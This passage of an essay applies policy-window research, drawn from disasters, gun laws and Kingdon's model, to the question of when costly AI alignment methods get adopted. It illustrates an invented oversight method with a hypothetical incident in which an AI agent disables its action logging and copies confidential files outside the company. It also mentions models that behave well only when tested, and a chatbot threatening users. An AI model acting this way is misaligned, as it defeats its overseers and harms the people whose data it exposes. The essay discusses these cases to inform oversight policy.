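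Mucciaroni reads the model as setting three necessary conditions: officials recognise a problem, a solution is available, and politics is favourable. The negative income tax met the first two and still failed in the Senate. So a method that is ready when the shock comes may have a chance of adoption (a₁ in the earlier inequality) well below one. The chance is lower still for a method that researchers start only after the shock (a₀), because it has had no softening up, and the officials who had to require it would never have heard of it even if engineers finished it in time.

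### The tests a proposal has to pass

Most policy ideas disappear, and Kingdon found that the survivors tend to pass several tests. A proposal has to be technically feasible, meaning it would work and somebody has thought through how to administer it. It has to fit the specialists' values, such as their views on fairness and on what government should do. Its cost has to be acceptable. Specialists also have to expect the public to tolerate it and enough politicians to support it.

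Nobody votes on proposals at this stage, and a proposal usually fails because people stop talking about it. The researchers who might have improved it move on to something with better prospects.

Solutions have to exist before a policy window opens, which is a reason to develop costly alignment methods early. The difficulty with this argument is that developers won't pay for a costly method in normal times, so the people able to build it have good reason to drop it before any window opens. The methods available in a crisis will therefore tend to be the less costly ones.

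The problem may be less severe than it looks, because the drawbacks people will tolerate can change. Mucciaroni points out that a solution that struggles for support while a problem seems under control will gain it more easily as the problem worsens, since the expected benefit grows. His example is the American tax reform of the 1980s. As tax loopholes cost the government more revenue, closing them became more attractive, because the money could pay for lower tax rates. Similarly, a method that slows a company by a fifth could be intolerable one year and acceptable the next. But specialists do much of their discarding in the first year, based on what seems tolerable then.

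This is a reason for a foundation or government agency to pay people to keep working on an unpopular method. The money can keep the method from disappearing, and it should make more difference here than it would for a cheap method that companies already want. But a grant can't persuade other specialists. If only the people it funds believe in the method, officials who consult specialists after an accident will hear mostly doubts.

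Who pays also matters. In health and transport, the fields Kingdon studied, cost often meant public spending. A rule requiring AI companies to use an expensive monitoring method would cost the Treasury little beyond inspectors' salaries, so it might easily pass a budget test. But the companies would have to pay for the method, and they would organise against the rule in the politics stream. Their opposition could be a bigger obstacle than a cost to taxpayers, because taxpayers are scattered and AI companies have lobbyists. Signé summarises work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". They argue that these companies influence which problems get attention, present their own platforms as the solution and lobby for the result.

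HIV treatment in Malawi is an encouraging example of an expensive proposal that survived. In 2011 the health ministry designed Option B+, a programme that put pregnant women with HIV on drugs for life even if they were not yet ill. The ministry kept the procedure simple because its clinics were short of staff and laboratories. The foreign donors who funded most of the country's HIV work worried about the cost. But the pilots produced evidence, and the simpler procedure let less specialised staff take over some of the work. By 2014 Malawi was technically ready to treat everyone with HIV but could not do so without the donors. After the World Health Organization recommended universal treatment in 2015–16, Malawi quickly changed its policy.

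So the proposal lasted because people were using it on a smaller scale, and an authority the donors respected ended the stalemate without the need for a disaster. The comparison with alignment methods is imperfect, since Malawi's government wanted the programme and only lacked the money, whereas an AI developer would slow itself down by adopting one. Still, a pilot at one willing company might help a costly method more than another paper about it would.

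The tests are also looser than Kingdon's account suggests. Cairney and Jones mention a study of China by Zhu (2008), who found that technical infeasibility could be a factor in policy change. They say this finding almost contradicts the model. They also contrast Kingdon with Baumgartner and Jones, two political scientists who argue that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. In some of those abrupt changes, an issue moves to officials who have no commitment to the existing policy, and a radical proposal succeeds with little softening up. For example, if responsibility for AI moved from commerce officials to a defence ministry after an accident, the ministry might adopt a method that the usual specialists had dismissed as too expensive. It might equally adopt a bad one, since its officials would know less than those specialists.

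### How well the model holds up

Scholars have cited Kingdon's book more than 12,000 times, but few have tested his model. Cairney and Jones report a count by Jones and colleagues (2014), who started with 1,933 citations of the model since 2000 and found 311 articles that really applied it. Of those, 88 per cent were qualitative and only 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then read 41 articles closely. Most came from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the model's leading developers, had compiled to illustrate research using it, so these should be among the best. Three of the 41 tested hypotheses, but they examined different things by different methods, so little can be concluded from their combined results. A year later, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) still complained that most scholars applied the model superficially.

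Researchers have found Kingdon's vocabulary useful beyond US federal policy. The 311 articles cover 65 countries, and many deal with cities, regions or the European Union. But being able to describe a case in Kingdon's terms is weak evidence that his model explains it correctly.

Mucciaroni points out that a government adopts a policy only if somebody in power has seen a problem and political conditions allow a response, so every adopted policy confirms Kingdon's model. He also thinks the model explains when policy changes better than it explains why officials choose one policy over another. The model would still hold if officials routinely picked the worst of several ready proposals. The second criticism is a bigger problem for the argument for pre-building, which depends on readiness affecting what officials choose.

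Researchers have tested whether the streams are separate, with conflicting results. Robinson and Eller (2010) surveyed school superintendents in Texas about who took part in local decisions on preventing violence. People who helped identify problems were much more likely to work on solutions too, which would not be expected if the streams were separate, and experts did not crowd out teachers and parents. McLendon (2003) studied how three American states came to consider decentralising their higher education and found, closer to Kingdon's account, that the streams were surprisingly independent. The plan for decentralisation existed before the problem that officials eventually used it to address. The size of the government might explain the difference, since in a school district the same few people handle both problems and solutions.

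AI policy probably resembles the school district in some ways. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the developers. The same person may discover a failure, propose a remedy and advise a government about both. If the streams are connected in this way, growing alarm about AI will lead more people to work on remedies, including expensive ones. Deliberately building remedies in advance would then make less difference, because some of the work would have happened anyway.

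### From the agenda to a decision

Kingdon mainly wanted to explain how a subject reaches the agenda, the list of subjects officials are seriously considering. Many proposals reach the agenda but are never adopted. In a 1995 book on privatisation in Britain and France, Zahariadis extended the model to cover decisions. In 2015 Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer divided the process into two couplings, which Signé describes. During an agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal and get officials to consider it seriously. During a decision window, supporters have to get the proposal adopted, so party numbers, vetoes and bargaining become important, and people who are good at getting proposals considered may be bad at this.

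Øvald (2024) revised this account, arguing that an agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something rather than a finished proposal. Participants who join after that may see the problem differently and redesign the remedy. Several of the studies that Cairney and Jones reviewed similarly found that governments adopted a vague solution and worked out the details later, sometimes at another level of government. In the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury also settled on its method only after Congress had voted.

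If AI policy works like this, a method may not have to be ready until somebody fills in the details, which could be a year or more after the crisis. That raises a₀ and so weakens the case for building early. But the delay also gives opponents a second chance to remove an expensive method from the plan, after most of the public has stopped watching.

A proposal can wait many years for favourable politics. Between 2008 and 2020, according to Signé, more than 100 initiatives and amendments to strengthen Mexico's tobacco law failed. Committees could block them, and the tobacco industry had close ties to the government. Meanwhile, campaigners surveyed smoking and tested whether smoke-free rules were workable. As they learned what persuaded different politicians, they also shifted from arguments about health to arguments about law, economics and protecting young people. The election of a new president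 with a legislative majority in 2018 gave them their opening, and the reform passed in 2022.

Signé chose two successes, Mexico and Malawi, to illustrate his advice. These cases show that patient preparation can work, but not how often it does.

### An invented method, from the laboratory to a rule

Suppose a university group invents staged approval, a method for checking AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own inside an AI company. Before an agent acts, it has to write out its next step in a restricted format. An older, better-studied model checks the step, and a person decides on the doubtful ones. In the group's tests, staged approval stops most of the planted sabotage but slows the agents' work by a fifth.

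The method could stall immediately on technical feasibility. The group has tested it on a freely downloadable model about a year behind the best, and engineers at the leading companies reply that their agents work in teams of hundreds and would overwhelm the checker. To answer them, the group needs access to a current model or a company willing to try the method on one real project, because more papers won't be enough.

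Suppose it gets a trial and the method works. Alignment researchers already like it, but a government would also consult economists, security officials and the companies' own policy staff. Some of them fear that slowing domestic companies would help foreign rivals. Others dislike any law that names a particular technique. The group redrafts its proposal as a performance standard, which requires a company to catch a stated share of planted sabotage by any method. Staged approval now shows that companies can meet the standard. The change wins over the people who object to naming a technique, but it also lets a company comply without using staged approval.

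The hardest test is whether companies will tolerate the slowdown. The group cuts it from 20 per cent to 4 by checking only agents that can change training code or security settings. If companies will accept 4 per cent voluntarily, this narrower version can be adopted without a crisis. The full version still needs one, because it also covers agents that could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. A patron would matter most while the full version waits, because somebody has to pay to maintain it and most of the researchers would rather work on the version that people are using.

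The public test is easier to pass, since most people can understand the idea of checking an AI's actions before it takes them. A legislator introduces a bill two years in a row, and it dies in committee both times. These failures are part of the softening up. Committee staff now know what staged approval is, and the companies have had to state their objections in public, where the group can answer them.

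Then a company's agent switches off the system that records its actions and copies confidential files to an outside server. Supporters of staged approval call this a failure of oversight. The company calls it a misconfigured permission, which it has already fixed. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis's *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon's framework was designed for situations like this, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The group is badly placed to settle the dispute because everyone knows which remedy it is promoting. An independent investigator who explained what went wrong without recommending a remedy would be more persuasive.

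Public anger might help less than the group hopes. Signé reports that Schiff (2024) found social media discussion of AI influenced what Congress paid attention to when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. The group would probably do better to talk about what the stolen files cost the company's customers.

In the politics stream, the companies lobby against the bill, and the governing party has members whose districts depend on data centres. The bill could easily fail here, and its best chance is a split in the industry. Companies that already use the 4 per cent version might support a rule that imposes the same burden on their rivals. A committee chair who has followed the subject since the first failed bill can use that split to put together a majority.

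The law that passes imposes a duty to maintain "effective oversight" of AI agents and gives a government agency eighteen months to write the details. Supporters of staged approval now have to win the argument again, in technical meetings where the companies' engineers outnumber the academics. If the group has kept the full version running on current models, the agency can compare that version's results with whatever the companies propose. If the full version last ran on an obsolete model, the group has eighteen months to catch up, and the agency will probably write the 4 per cent version into the rule.

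## When a crisis opens a policy window and when it does not

In the invented case of staged approval, one alarming incident revived a bill that had failed twice. Real disasters produce legislation much less reliably. Some lead to a string of new laws, while others bring little beyond emergency relief.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that can change the agenda. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, defines it as an event that is or could be harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. The timing matters because officials and interest groups usually learn of a worsening statistic before the public does and can decide how to present it, but a sudden disaster gives them no time to do so. By this definition, a failure that an AI company finds in its own logs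 is not a focusing event until outsiders hear of it, and the company may get to choose when they do.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his model, the attention a disaster gets depends on the deaths and damage it causes, how widely it is felt, how much the media cover it, how many groups speak up about it, and what they think of existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes.

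Earthquakes have led to many laws. In 1933 one at Long Beach, near Los Angeles, wrecked several schools, and California responded with the Field Act, which required stronger school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the state passed laws on mapping faults, making hospitals safer and installing instruments to record how the ground and buildings shake. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977. By contrast, in 2005 Birkland could name only one hurricane that had influenced state policy to a comparable degree, Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992. Congress didn't create a national programme for wind damage until 2004, and modelled it on the earthquake programme.

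The difference also appears in testimony to Congress. Witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief when a hearing concerned a particular earthquake, and about the national programme at other earthquake hearings. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief whether or not the hearing concerned a particular hurricane. So even in earthquake policy, which has the better record, people did much of the work on prevention when there was no recent disaster to discuss.

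Birkland attributes much of this to an organised profession. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the city's boosters denied that it had an earthquake problem, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. Over the following decades, structural engineering became a separate discipline, and engineers adapted research on nuclear blasts to ordinary buildings. By the 1970s the field had a policy entrepreneur in Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and an ally in Senator Alan Cranston. Hurricane specialists were fewer and had little presence in Washington.

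The 1906 earthquake gives some reason for hope if the first serious AI accident changes no laws. It did little for building safety at the time, but it gave specialists a reason to organise, so they were already organised when later earthquakes struck. They could also use disasters in other countries. Birkland links two 1986 Californian laws to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the profession, though, because the two hazards differ in other ways. Forecasters can warn people to evacuate before a hurricane, whereas earthquakes come without warning and people dread them more. Large earthquakes kept striking California, while hurricane damage was scattered. Protection against earthquakes is mostly a matter of engineering, but protection against hurricanes depends more on limiting where people may build, which landowners dislike. A costly alignment method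 is engineering, like earthquake protection, but to a company that has to use it, it will feel like a limit on what the company may do with its property, as building restrictions do to landowners.

### Disasters in 85 countries

Birkland traces the 1977 programme to several earthquakes, including one in China and one in Alaska thirteen years earlier. A historian who can look that far back and that far away can find a disaster behind almost any law. An estimate of how often disasters lead to reform has to start from a list of disasters, including those that no reform followed.

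*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether disasters were followed by policy change in 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, in areas such as early warning and public education. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared that change with the country's disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011, each measured relative to what was normal for that country. The disaster database held 10,976 events going back to 1970.

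Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Using a baseline of ten years or forty made little difference, and adjusting for the countries' starting scores did not change the result. About three-quarters of the countries reported some progress, but recent disasters didn't explain which ones did. Chile and Japan, both rich, each had economic losses more than three times their thirty-year average. Chile reported the second-largest improvement, while Japan, whose losses included those from the 2011 tsunami and the nuclear disaster at Fukushima, reported none.

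The Japanese score is a reason to doubt the measure. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and for a time had every reactor shut down, which is a large policy change by most standards. Governments also scored themselves, and officials who have just watched their system fail may score it more harshly. The scores can also hide quick reforms. If a country suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed within a year, the reform would raise its score for the first period, and the country could then appear to make no progress in the second. The study is good evidence against a general tendency for disasters to improve policy, but it could easily miss a few quick, dramatic reforms.

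Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, also conclude that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though they can be important precursors of it. So p, the probability of a demand shock in the pre-building argument, may be much lower than the probability of a serious accident. These findings are weaker evidence about the value of being ready. Nohrstedt and colleagues didn't record which countries already had proposals waiting, so their data can't show whether those countries did better.

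### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun law provides a cleaner test, because nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares how gun legislation changed in states after a mass shooting with how it changed in the other states over the same years. It uses 169 shootings from 1989 to 2014 that each killed at least four people, and the 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

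A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced the following year in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3 per cent. The response was very large relative to the harm, since mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths. The researchers roughly estimate that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. Media attention probably explains part of this. Each hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news was associated with a 13 per cent rise in bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

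Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Democratic legislatures did not pass significantly more gun laws than usual, and Luca and colleagues found no significant overall effect on laws tightening restrictions. Poliquin gives the example of Texas, which in 2021 stopped requiring a licence or training to carry a handgun, two years after a shooting at a Walmart in El Paso. He acknowledges exceptions, such as California's stricter laws after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino.

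Public opinion doesn't explain the pattern very well, since polls have found that about 90 per cent of Republicans favour background checks for all gun sales. Luca and colleagues suggest that parties act on the issues their own supporters care about and trust them to handle, and that gun owners were better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. This fits Birkland's point about organised communities, because the better-organised side used the opportunity the shootings created.

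The results on whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions are shakier than others. Two people classified each law from a summary, and the pairs agreed only about half the time, so these results are based on 37 per cent of the laws. The method also can't detect a shooting's effect on the whole country, because it compares one state with the rest.

Shootings that killed ten or more people may be different. They seemed to lead to tighter laws under both parties, but only eleven cases support this. Florida's response to a later shooting fits the pattern. Within weeks of the 2018 killing of seventeen people at a school in Parkland, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and allowed courts to take guns from people they judged dangerous. A year later, it voted to let more teachers carry guns.

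The earlier inequality has no term for this kind of outcome. Its worst case is that a crisis leaves a prepared method unused, but a crisis can also help opponents pass the opposite policy. Birkland describes natural disasters as a field of "policies without publics", in which technical experts get their way partly because hardly anyone else is organised. Gun policy, by contrast, has determined campaigners on both sides. If AI policy stays closer to disaster policy, a method that experts support has a fair chance of being adopted after an accident. If it becomes more like gun policy, an accident will mostly strengthen groups that are already strong, probably including the AI companies.

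### Deciding what happened

After a school shooting, one person may conclude that guns are too easy to buy and another that teachers should have been armed, so they support different laws. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, call this struggle over the meaning of a crisis a framing contest. Governments and their critics both try to avoid blame, strengthen their own position and advance the policies they already favoured.

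Boin and 't Hart place competing accounts of a crisis on a spectrum. At one end, people blame something external, such as the weather, a foreign power or a technology outside anyone's full control, and say that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. The natural response is to repair the damage and carry on. At the other end, people treat the crisis as a symptom of something wrong with the system, which implies reform. Some deny that there is a crisis at all. The account that prevails largely determines what happens next, but Boin and 't Hart think it is hard to predict which one will, since that depends on how good the story is, who tells it and who is listening.

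Companies also have familiar explanations for crises. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers after contaminated hamburgers made customers ill, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for a fatal crash. Birkland lists three explanations for the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989: an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. None of these involves the ship's design, though Congress eventually changed that too. An AI company could blame a customer's settings, a contractor or a hacker, and sometimes it would be right. People have already interpreted the 2026 attack involving Hugging Face in very different ways.

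The effect of a crisis can depend heavily on which explanation of it prevails, as it did with Sputnik. Most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet progress in rocketry, but the satellite's launch in October 1957 alarmed them. A US admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the people who said that America was falling behind won the argument. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act. The National Science Foundation, which had started with about a tenth of the budget its champion Vannevar Bush wanted, had three times its pre-Sputnik budget by 1959. The shock greatly helped a cause that already had a plan and an agency, but it also sped up the race with the Soviet Union. An AI failure that Americans blamed on falling behind China could speed up a race in the same way, and anyone promoting a method that slows companies down would then be worse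 off than before the failure.

### Gwern's and Elmore's objections

Gwern makes a version of this point when he says that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. He considers the usual definition circular: people say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot, but they only call something a warning shot if it makes them take the danger seriously.

He also explains why early failures are unlikely to persuade people. A system too weak to do real harm will look incompetent when it tries. The Bing chatbot's threats against users became a joke because it obviously couldn't carry them out. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and people got used to the idea of a chatbot making threats. Near misses can even reassure people. Some see the Cold War's false alarms as evidence that nuclear war nearly happened, while others see them as evidence that the safeguards worked. Investigators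 of industrial accidents often find that staff had learned to ignore a series of earlier warnings because nothing bad had followed.

AI makes this harder because the danger people are asked to infer is much larger than the harm they can see. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives this gap as part of the reason many people are still waiting for more evidence.

Elmore describes how a real disaster might fail to serve as a warning. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead, and kills them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while their lawyers look for explanations that protect them. Families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still paying attention are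 debating end-of-life care.

Elmore's scenario is probably too pessimistic about whether people would learn that the software was responsible. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, including many in hospitals, people knew the cause within hours. Thousands of deaths involving the same software would surely attract investigators. The scenario is more convincing about the next step, because establishing why the software killed the patients, and whether the next system would do the same, is much harder than establishing that it killed them.

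She proposes teaching people about the risk beforehand, so that they recognise a warning when it comes, and uses herself as an example. ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation persuaded her that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job in another field and founded the campaign group PauseAI US. It affected her so strongly because she already knew the arguments for why computers would struggle with language. Millions of other people saw the same program, and very few quit their jobs. She recommends teaching a general understanding of the danger, because people who are taught a specific scenario may take it as a prediction and miss the disaster that happens instead.

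Yudkowsky makes a related claim that there is no fire alarm for human-level AI. As Grace (2021) explains it, he thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to act. People in a smoky room may each suspect a fire but stay seated for fear of looking foolish. Once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky did not expect any development in AI to do this. On his account, people could worry privately after an accident and still do nothing, because each would be waiting for the others.

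### Why preparation may still help

Events can persuade people, so Gwern would be wrong if he meant that they never do. The Mexico City earthquake helped persuade California to act, although it happened in another country. Engineers had already shown how shaking destroys buildings, so they could explain what the damage meant for California. People reached a conclusion, as Gwern says they must, but the engineers had supplied most of the reasoning in advance.

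Attention also comes in bursts, as the rise in gun bills shows. Some commenters on Elmore's post suggested talking about windows of opportunity instead of warning shots, because people can prepare for a window without hoping for a disaster. They thought anyone who expects such windows should keep proposals ready, get to know officials early, and avoid damaging their credibility with claims that will sound reasonable only later. Elmore agreed with all of it. She objects to people who wait for a disaster to persuade others instead of doing it themselves, and she thinks the results of a warning shot will be proportional to the work done beforehand.

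*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that preparation for ambiguous incidents may be especially valuable, and that almost nobody is doing it. This seems right. Preparation would matter less after a catastrophe with an obvious cause, which would persuade many people anyway, or after a trivial fault, which would persuade hardly anyone. In between, it matters a lot who can explain the incident first and support the explanation with evidence.

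Gun control may become a test of this. In the UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expects its supporters to do better in future because they are now more organised, with well-informed people ready to promote specific policies whenever the subject is in the news. His own results suggest a reason for caution, which is that the other side prepares too. Campaigners who are better prepared than they used to be may still be less prepared than their opponents. After an accident, an AI company will have lawyers, engineers and a press office working on its account within hours, and it will hold the only complete records of what its system did.

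### Matching the method to the diagnosis

A technical method also has to meet a requirement that isn't explicit in Kingdon's tests. People have to agree on what caused the accident, and the method has to be an obvious remedy for that cause. The Field Act met this requirement easily. School buildings had collapsed, engineers knew how to build stronger ones, and the law required districts to build them.

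AI accidents will rarely be so clear. In the staged-approval example, officials could explain the stolen files in several ways. If they accept the company's story of a misconfigured permission, the remedy is to check permissions. If they blame an outside hacker, they will want better security. A method that checks each of the agent's actions, however good, will look like the natural response only if they conclude that the agent worked around its restrictions to pursue a goal of its own.

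A crisis is less likely to help methods that address subtle problems. A technique for detecting whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested might be very valuable, but most officials have never heard of the problem, and an accident may not make it visible. Supporters of the technique would have to explain the problem long before they could use an accident to promote the solution. A general technique that makes many kinds of failure slightly less likely is also hard to promote this way, because no single accident clearly shows the need for it.

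Developers of an alignment method could improve its chances of adoption by preparing to test it on the accident itself. With a full record of what the agent did, they could run staged approval over the same sequence of actions and show the step at which it would have stopped the agent. This would persuade an official more than a good average score on a benchmark, but it requires records that the company holds. California's earthquake-recording instruments are a useful precedent. They prevented no damage themselves, but they let engineers measure what happened in later earthquakes instead of arguing about it. A rule requiring AI companies to keep detailed logs and give them to independent investigators would cost far less than most alignment methods, and the logs could determine whether there is a reason to require the expensive ones.

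Agreement on what caused a crisis may not be enough to get a slower method adopted, because an easier fix often addresses the same cause. If a company can plausibly say that a corrected permission would have prevented the theft, few governments will make it accept a 20 per cent slowdown. Supporters of the slower method would also have to show that the easier fix would have failed, for instance by correcting the permission, rerunning the task and observing the agent find another way out.

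## How long policy windows stay open

Supporters of a slow method need time to show that an easier fix would have failed. The argument for pre-building assumes that they will get little time, and that a window closes before engineers can develop a method from scratch. Most political scientists would agree that windows are short. Kingdon wrote that they "do not stay open long". Ansell, Boin and Kuipers, in *Institutional crisis and the policy agenda*, treat it as the standard view that a crisis opens a window briefly, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them. Writers who call windows short rarely give a figure for how long they last.

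Policy windows are hard to time because nobody can observe them directly. If a bill passes, the window was evidently open that day, but if nothing passes, the window may have been shut, or it may have been open while nobody had a decent proposal. Researchers therefore time proxies, such as news coverage, public concern, speeches and bills in a legislature, the dates on which laws pass, or how long people keep paying for protection.

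The same policy window can look much shorter when measured by news coverage than by legislation. Simonpoli (2023) names the European migrant crisis of 2015 and the invasion of Ukraine among events that dominated public life for a while and then seemed to fade with little trace. That is a fair description of news coverage, but the European Union adopted a large overhaul of its asylum rules in 2024, nine years after the crisis, and the US Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine fifteen months after Simonpoli wrote.

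### Why windows close

The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close. People may think they have fixed the problem, or decide the effort is going nowhere and stop spending time on it. The crisis may pass, an important official may leave, or no single alternative may emerge for people to support.

Pre-building directly addresses only the lack of an alternative, but this complicates the argument. If officials lose interest partly because they have nothing to adopt, a ready method will keep the window open longer, so the window's length can't be treated as fixed when comparing it with the time a method needs. The belief that the problem is fixed shortens the window. In the staged-approval example, the company corrects a permission and announces the correction. Officials who accept this may consider the matter closed while the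 public is still angry, and a costly method would then lose its chance to a cheap one within days.

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how the public loses interest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists, but few people apart from experts notice. In the second, a dramatic event causes alarm and euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem without much sacrifice. In the third, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Interest declines in the fourth, and in the long fifth stage the issue gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes set up earlier keep working. In passages reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), Downs says interest declines because some people become discouraged, others feel threatened by thinking about the problem, and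 others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.

This is especially bad for costly methods, because in Downs's account enthusiasm ends when people discover the cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs doesn't make clear whether this happens before or after the government acts. If it happens afterwards, there is already a law and an agency, and both remain when interest fades. It still seems better for supporters of a costly method to publish the alignment tax years before the law passes than to keep quiet about it until afterwards. Keeping quiet would be dishonest and would probably fail, since the companies would publish their own estimate on the first day, and a number is less of a shock when everyone has already heard it.

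Downs never said how long the cycle takes, and he didn't think every issue went through it. He thought the problems most likely to do so were those that hurt a minority and arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few. He expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, people could blame it on a small number of companies, and much of the remedy was technical. A frightening AI accident might share several of these features, though the danger that most worries alignment researchers is not visible.

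### News coverage and parliamentary talk

News coverage of an issue seems to fade quickly. After the Newtown school shooting of December 2012, The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quoted the political scientist Danny Hayes on the usual pattern, an avalanche of coverage followed by an inevitable decline unless new events renew it. Hayes thinks journalists find it hard to tell a story about agreement, so coverage lasts mainly where the parties fight. This is awkward for anyone hoping to pass a safety rule, because the conflict that prolongs coverage also makes votes harder to find.

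*Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) contains data that can be used to estimate the rate of decline, although Howlett collected it for another purpose. He counted how often six issues (acid rain, nuclear power, the constitution, Native affairs, drug abuse and capital punishment) came up each month in the Canadian parliament and press between 1977 and 1992. For parliamentary debates, the correlation between one month's count and the next ranged from 0.33 for nuclear power to 0.51 for acid rain. If a burst of talk fades at a constant rate, those correlations imply that between a third and a half of it remains after one month, and between a tenth and a quarter after two. The press correlations vary more, from 0.20 for drug abuse to 0.72 for the constitution.

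This calculation is crude because Parliament's recesses and ordinary month-to-month noise lower the correlations, so real interest probably fades more slowly than the figures suggest. It also measures only talk, and a minister who has stopped giving speeches about nuclear safety may still have officials drafting a bill.

### A new government's first months

Milton and Rose Friedman's figure of six to nine months comes from their book *Tyranny of the Status Quo* (1984). Wordsmith's *Good advice from Mr Friedman* quotes their warning that a government which fails to act decisively in that time will not get another chance. After that, they say, interest groups, politicians and bureaucrats recover and block further change.

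The Friedmans' figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Kirkus Reviews traced it to a quick reading of Ronald Reagan's first term and a misreading of the New Deal. In the reviewer's view, the New Deal's radical measures came only shortly before the 1936 election. That understates Franklin Roosevelt's first hundred days, which produced fifteen major laws. But Congress did not pass the Social Security Act or the law protecting trade unions until the summer of 1935, more than two years into his presidency. Major reforms after the Friedmans' book did not fit the rule either. Reagan signed the decade's major tax reform 21 months into his second term, and Barack Obama's consumer finance agency took eighteen months.

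Dominguez (2005) later measured how often Congress voted the way the president had publicly asked it to, from Kennedy to Clinton. According to Pacific Standard, presidents won 88 per cent of these votes in their first hundred days, 78 per cent in the second hundred and 74 per cent in the third, compared with 65 per cent in years without an inauguration. This early advantage shrinks over roughly the period the Friedmans had in mind. But presidents still win about two-thirds of these votes in an ordinary year, so the window remains at least partly open.

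Dominguez's counts include routine votes, and a new president may schedule the easiest ones first, which would exaggerate the early advantage. In a working paper, *The President's Honeymoon with Congress*, Dominguez finds that the advantage is clear under divided government but much less so when the president's party holds both chambers.

Presidents' popularity follows a different schedule from their success in Congress. Gallup counted how long each president's approval stayed above 55 per cent, the historical average. The average was 26 months for presidents from Truman to Nixon, but only seven for those from Ford to George W. Bush. The American Presidency Project's *Presidential Job Approval Ratings Following the First 100 Days* (2021) compiled figures for eleven presidents. After a hundred days, approval had risen for six of them and fallen for only four, by three or four points each.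 Success in Congress therefore starts to slip while most presidents are at least as popular as when they took office, which suggests that opponents getting organised, or the agenda filling up, matters more than the public changing its mind.

Keeler (1993), in *Opening the Window for Reform*, argued that policy windows are largest when a severe crisis coincides with a big election victory. His argument is more about how much reform a window allows than how long it lasts. Work by Frendreis, Tatalovich and Schaff (2001), summarised by Good Authority, fits this. Congress passes more laws in a president's first hundred days when the economy is doing badly and when voters have strongly backed the president's party, although the number of laws passed in that period has fallen over time. An AI accident just before an election that changes the government could therefore do more to get a costly alignment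 method adopted than the same accident two years later.

### From the event to the law

The time between a crisis and the law that follows it gives a minimum length for the policy window. Congress passed the bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. California passed the Field Act one month after the Long Beach earthquake, and the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Other laws took much longer. The requirement to report cyber incidents came 15 months after the SolarWinds breach, and the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came 22 months after Lehman's failure.

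The fast laws mostly gave existing officials more money or power, or set a standard that engineers already knew how to meet. The slow ones imposed new duties on an industry that was able to fight them. A rule requiring AI companies to accept a large slowdown would belong with the slow laws, so its supporters should probably expect it to take one or two years to pass. They would also have to keep going when the effort looks lost, as financial reform looked in late 2009.

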